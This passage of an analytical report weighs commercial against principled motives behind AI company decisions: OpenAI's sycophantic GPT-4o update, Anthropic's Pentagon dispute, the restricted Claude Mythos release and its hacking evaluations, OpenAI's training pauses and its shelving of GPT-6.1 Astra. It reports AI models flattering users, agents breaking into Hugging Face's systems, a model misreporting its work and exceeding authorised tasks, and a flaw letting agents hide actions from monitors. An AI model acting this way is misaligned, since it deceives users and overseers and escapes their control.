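| Specific test for flattery | None at this stage, though staff had discussed the risk |

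OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, even though testers were uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI didn't say what the episode cost. Withdrawing the new version probably cost little, because it had been out for only four days and the old one was ready. OpenAI had more at stake in users' attachment to ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

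A product-first explanation of the launch is that OpenAI overrode its testers because listening to them would have delayed a version that people enjoyed. This explanation would start from the user trial, since such trials record ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, all of which matter to a company that wants people to keep coming back.

The best rival explanation is a gap in the testing. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. A company that simply wanted to make a helpful product would also look at user approval. Flattery may even be bad for business in the long run, since people stop relying on an adviser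 who praises everything, so a competent company that cared only about profit might have regretted the launch too. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

However, the gap in testing could itself reflect a preference for shipping, since OpenAI had known about the risk for some time and had not built a test for it.

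Internal messages about the launch would be the most useful evidence, especially if they showed whether anyone had cited a growth target or a deadline when dismissing the testers' doubts. As for the withdrawal, if people used ChatGPT more during those four days and OpenAI's managers knew it, the managers gave up some short-term gain by restoring the old version. If users were complaining or leaving, the withdrawal made ordinary business sense.

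### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides later clashed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

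Anthropic refused to give way. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions, and two courts reached different results:

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
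| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanent order against the designation | The designation stands |

The California judge called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the Washington court's reasoning. Anthropic was challenging the Washington ruling in mid-November, but the designation remained in force, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert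 Smith Freehills Kramer.

The cost goes beyond Anthropic's own contract. The Pentagon can tell other contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and it set a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. Contractors don't have to act until a contracting officer instructs them in writing, but some may drop Claude anyway to avoid the risk, so the total loss is hard to estimate.

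The best profit-motive explanation is that Anthropic refused in order to build its reputation. It sells mainly to businesses, and standing up to the Pentagon may make it look more trustworthy to customers who worry about their data, especially those abroad. The refusal may also have helped it keep researchers who would resign over autonomous weapons and are expensive to replace. Anthropic may also have expected the government to back down, in which case it did not intend to accept the losses it suffered.

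Anthropic's leaders may have thought that these two uses were wrong or that Claude was too unreliable for them. They had not refused military work in general. Their limits were narrow enough to keep most of the revenue, which fits a profit motive, but they also fit a specific moral objection.

Anthropic's legal defeat slightly strengthens the case that its refusal was sincere. If the Washington court was right that the contract term prompted the government's action, Anthropic could probably have avoided the penalty by accepting the term, so keeping its limits caused the loss. If the California judge was right, Anthropic's public statements caused at least part of the damage, and a critic could argue that the company might have refused quietly but spoke out for the publicity.

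Neither court decided whether Anthropic hoped to gain from the limits. The California court found that the company had no bad motive in its dealings with the Pentagon, and the Washington court did not dispute this, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Bad motive here meant hostility or sabotage, so the finding does not rule out a desire for good publicity.

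According to Steptoe, Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that a possible operation would violate Claude's terms of use. The timing of this objection could help to distinguish between the explanations. A wish for publicity would explain little if the company objected before the dispute became public, because it would have risked annoying an important customer when no one else was watching. The reputational explanation would remain plausible if the objection came only after the dispute was in the news. Internal forecasts would also help, because a refusal is much better evidence of principle if executives expected something like the designation than if they thought the government was bluffing.

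### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Critics doubted both the company's claims about the model and its reasons for restricting access. Within days an independent body had tested the model's hacking ability.

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It has tested AI systems' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

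In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other tests simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

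Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress.

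These results confirm part of Anthropic's warning. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, concluded from this that the question was still open. Willison (2026) thought the tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. These views are compatible, because Willison was writing about the model's skill and Quinn about how much danger it posed. The tests did not measure Anthropic's broader claim that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

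The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute's job was not to judge Anthropic's motives. Its results still affect the argument about motives a little, because they make one version of the marketing explanation less likely. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Explanation of the restricted release | Probability before the tests | Chance of strong results if it is true | Probability after the tests |
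| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The ability is real and Anthropic held the model back for safety | 40% | 0.9 | 55% |
| The ability is real and Anthropic held the model back for profit | 30% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Anthropic exaggerated the ability for profit | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |

The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding. The combined probability of the two profit explanations falls from 60 to about 45 per cent, entirely because exaggeration now looks unlikely. Someone who already accepted that the ability was real learns nothing about the motive from the tests, because the odds between the first two rows stay at 4 to 3.

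By restricting access to Mythos, Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release. That could be a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many customers it could serve. A large model needs a lot of computing power, and if Anthropic was short of it, the company could not have sold Mythos widely in April even if it had considered the model safe. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, a blog post about OpenAI, the software developer Reece (2026) remarks that the computing power Anthropic was renting from Elon Musk's company seemed to have "finally paid off" by September. This is an outsider's impression, but it is consistent with an earlier shortage.

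The most persuasive profit-motive explanation for limiting access to Mythos combines a shortage of computers with marketing. Anthropic could sell limited access to large companies, attract attention before its share sale, and present the shortage as an act of responsibility. Limiting access also avoided the legal trouble that might follow if a customer used Mythos to commit a crime.

Confirming the model's ability may even have increased its commercial value. Willison quotes Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos kept improving as the institute let it process more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Breunig inferred that defenders would have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers used exploiting them, which would give defenders a reason to buy more tokens.

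The rival explanation is that Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. A flaw that Mythos finds is useful to both attackers and defenders until someone repairs it, so giving Apple and Amazon the model before everyone else would make sense even if Anthropic earned nothing from it. The test results support this explanation because they showed that the danger to weakly defended networks was real.

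The two explanations predict different timing for wider access. A company giving defenders a head start would wait for them to repair the flaws that Mythos had found, even if it had spare computing power. A company short of computing power would widen access once it had more, whether or not the repairs were complete. Anthropic's internal estimates of how many customers it could have served in April would therefore be very informative, as would a record of how many flaws remained unrepaired when it relaxed the limits.

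### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed its own work several times after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Stopped advanced models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet |
| August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
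| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |
| 1 October | Resumed training its most advanced models |

The August measures had a second cause. OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest danger level in its safety policy.

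OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the cost of the pauses, but it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring its models took additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used to run them. Monitoring continues after a pause ends, so its expense may eventually matter more than the two lost weeks.

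Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during the pause in August.

Self-interest could explain the training pauses even if conscience played little part. The July attack had reached four other services, and another such incident could have brought lawsuits, hostile legislation and lost customers. A company might accept two weeks' delay to avoid that. An agent that can break out of a test environment also threatens OpenAI's own systems and secrets.

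The rival explanation is that OpenAI's leaders thought the training itself was dangerous to other people. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said it was tightening standards both because of the Hugging Face attack and because models were becoming more capable. Concern for outsiders and concern about lawsuits lead to nearly the same precautions, since the people a runaway agent harms are also the ones likely to sue.

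OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a separate case because a release brings in revenue directly. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks people had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, though it had improved on "model laziness", according to NDTV Profit's *GPT-6.1 Astra*.

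Few businesses would want a model to have access to their accounts or customer records if it exceeded its instructions and hid the fact, so OpenAI might have had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to scrap the release. It also had plenty of other products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and it said others were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's article to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day.

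Reece also gives a reason to think the decision was costly. He expected it to disappoint people whom Anthropic had lured away with the price and quality of Claude Opus 5.5. Some of them may have been waiting for a better model from OpenAI, so a delay gave Anthropic more time to keep them. A company under that pressure would have been tempted to release a model only slightly below its standard.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said in 2025 that it would let behaviour problems block a model's launch even if user trials went well. Shelving GPT-6.1 also fits that promise. It was an easier case, because GPT-6.1's faults showed up in formal tests, whereas GPT-4o's critics inside the company had only a feeling that something was off.

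User trials of GPT-6.1 could distinguish between the explanations. If people preferred it to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because it worked harder, OpenAI gave up a popular product for safety or its longer-term reputation. If they found it annoying or untrustworthy, the decision is evidence of little more than ordinary quality control.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resumed training after its pauses because the safeguards were ready or because waiting had become too expensive. To tell, they would need a list of restart conditions that OpenAI had written before it knew how long they would take to meet. OpenAI says it used the September pause to let teams of agents attack its defences, and that it fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks after the restart, the outside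 evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Employees who gave up equity

Employees at frontier developers usually receive part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over time. Someone who resigns early or quarrels with the company can lose a lot of money.

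When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit papers asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he kept his. His refusal is still informative because he expected to lose them when he made it.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Staying would have made him a shareholder at about the time the company went public. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

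Jacob Coxon gave up shares, so a cynical explanation of his resignation has to rest on other possible gains. His resignation post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and that much attention can lead to paid speeches, a book or a senior job. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he could probably find well-paid work whenever he wanted. His OpenAI shares might also rise in value if he damaged a competitor.

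The last suggestion is weak, because Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. A pause would be bad for OpenAI's shares too. The simpler explanation is that he believed what he wrote. He may also have left before vesting partly so that others would believe him, which is compatible with sincerity.

His later choices could help distinguish the two. If he took a lucrative job with a competing developer, his warning would look less principled. If he gave away his OpenAI shares or turned down well-paid work on similar models, a financial explanation would be very hard to sustain. Kokotajlo's case needs less follow-up, since few people would risk shares they already owned on the chance of making the money back through fame.

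Even the most convincing sacrifice is evidence about the person who makes it, and does not show why that person's employer issued a warning or delayed a model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He was well placed to know what his colleagues thought, but four months of research gave him a less complete view of how executives decided what to publish.

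Coxon's testimony about Anthropic's conduct is more useful evidence than his sacrifice. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would make it do so later. A disillusioned former employee had little reason to say this unless he believed it, so it counts somewhat against a product-first explanation of Anthropic's conduct while he worked there, but not of its conduct before he joined.

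A resignation also doesn't show that people who stay are motivated by money. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear but kept his job. He may think he can do more good inside the company, or his shares may make that easier to believe.

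OpenAI's exit papers are better evidence about a company than either resignation. They show that in 2024 OpenAI was willing to use employees' shares to discourage criticism. It may have done so to protect its valuation, or it may have copied a harsh standard contract without much thought. Drafts and emails about the share clause could show whether the people who approved it had safety critics in mind.
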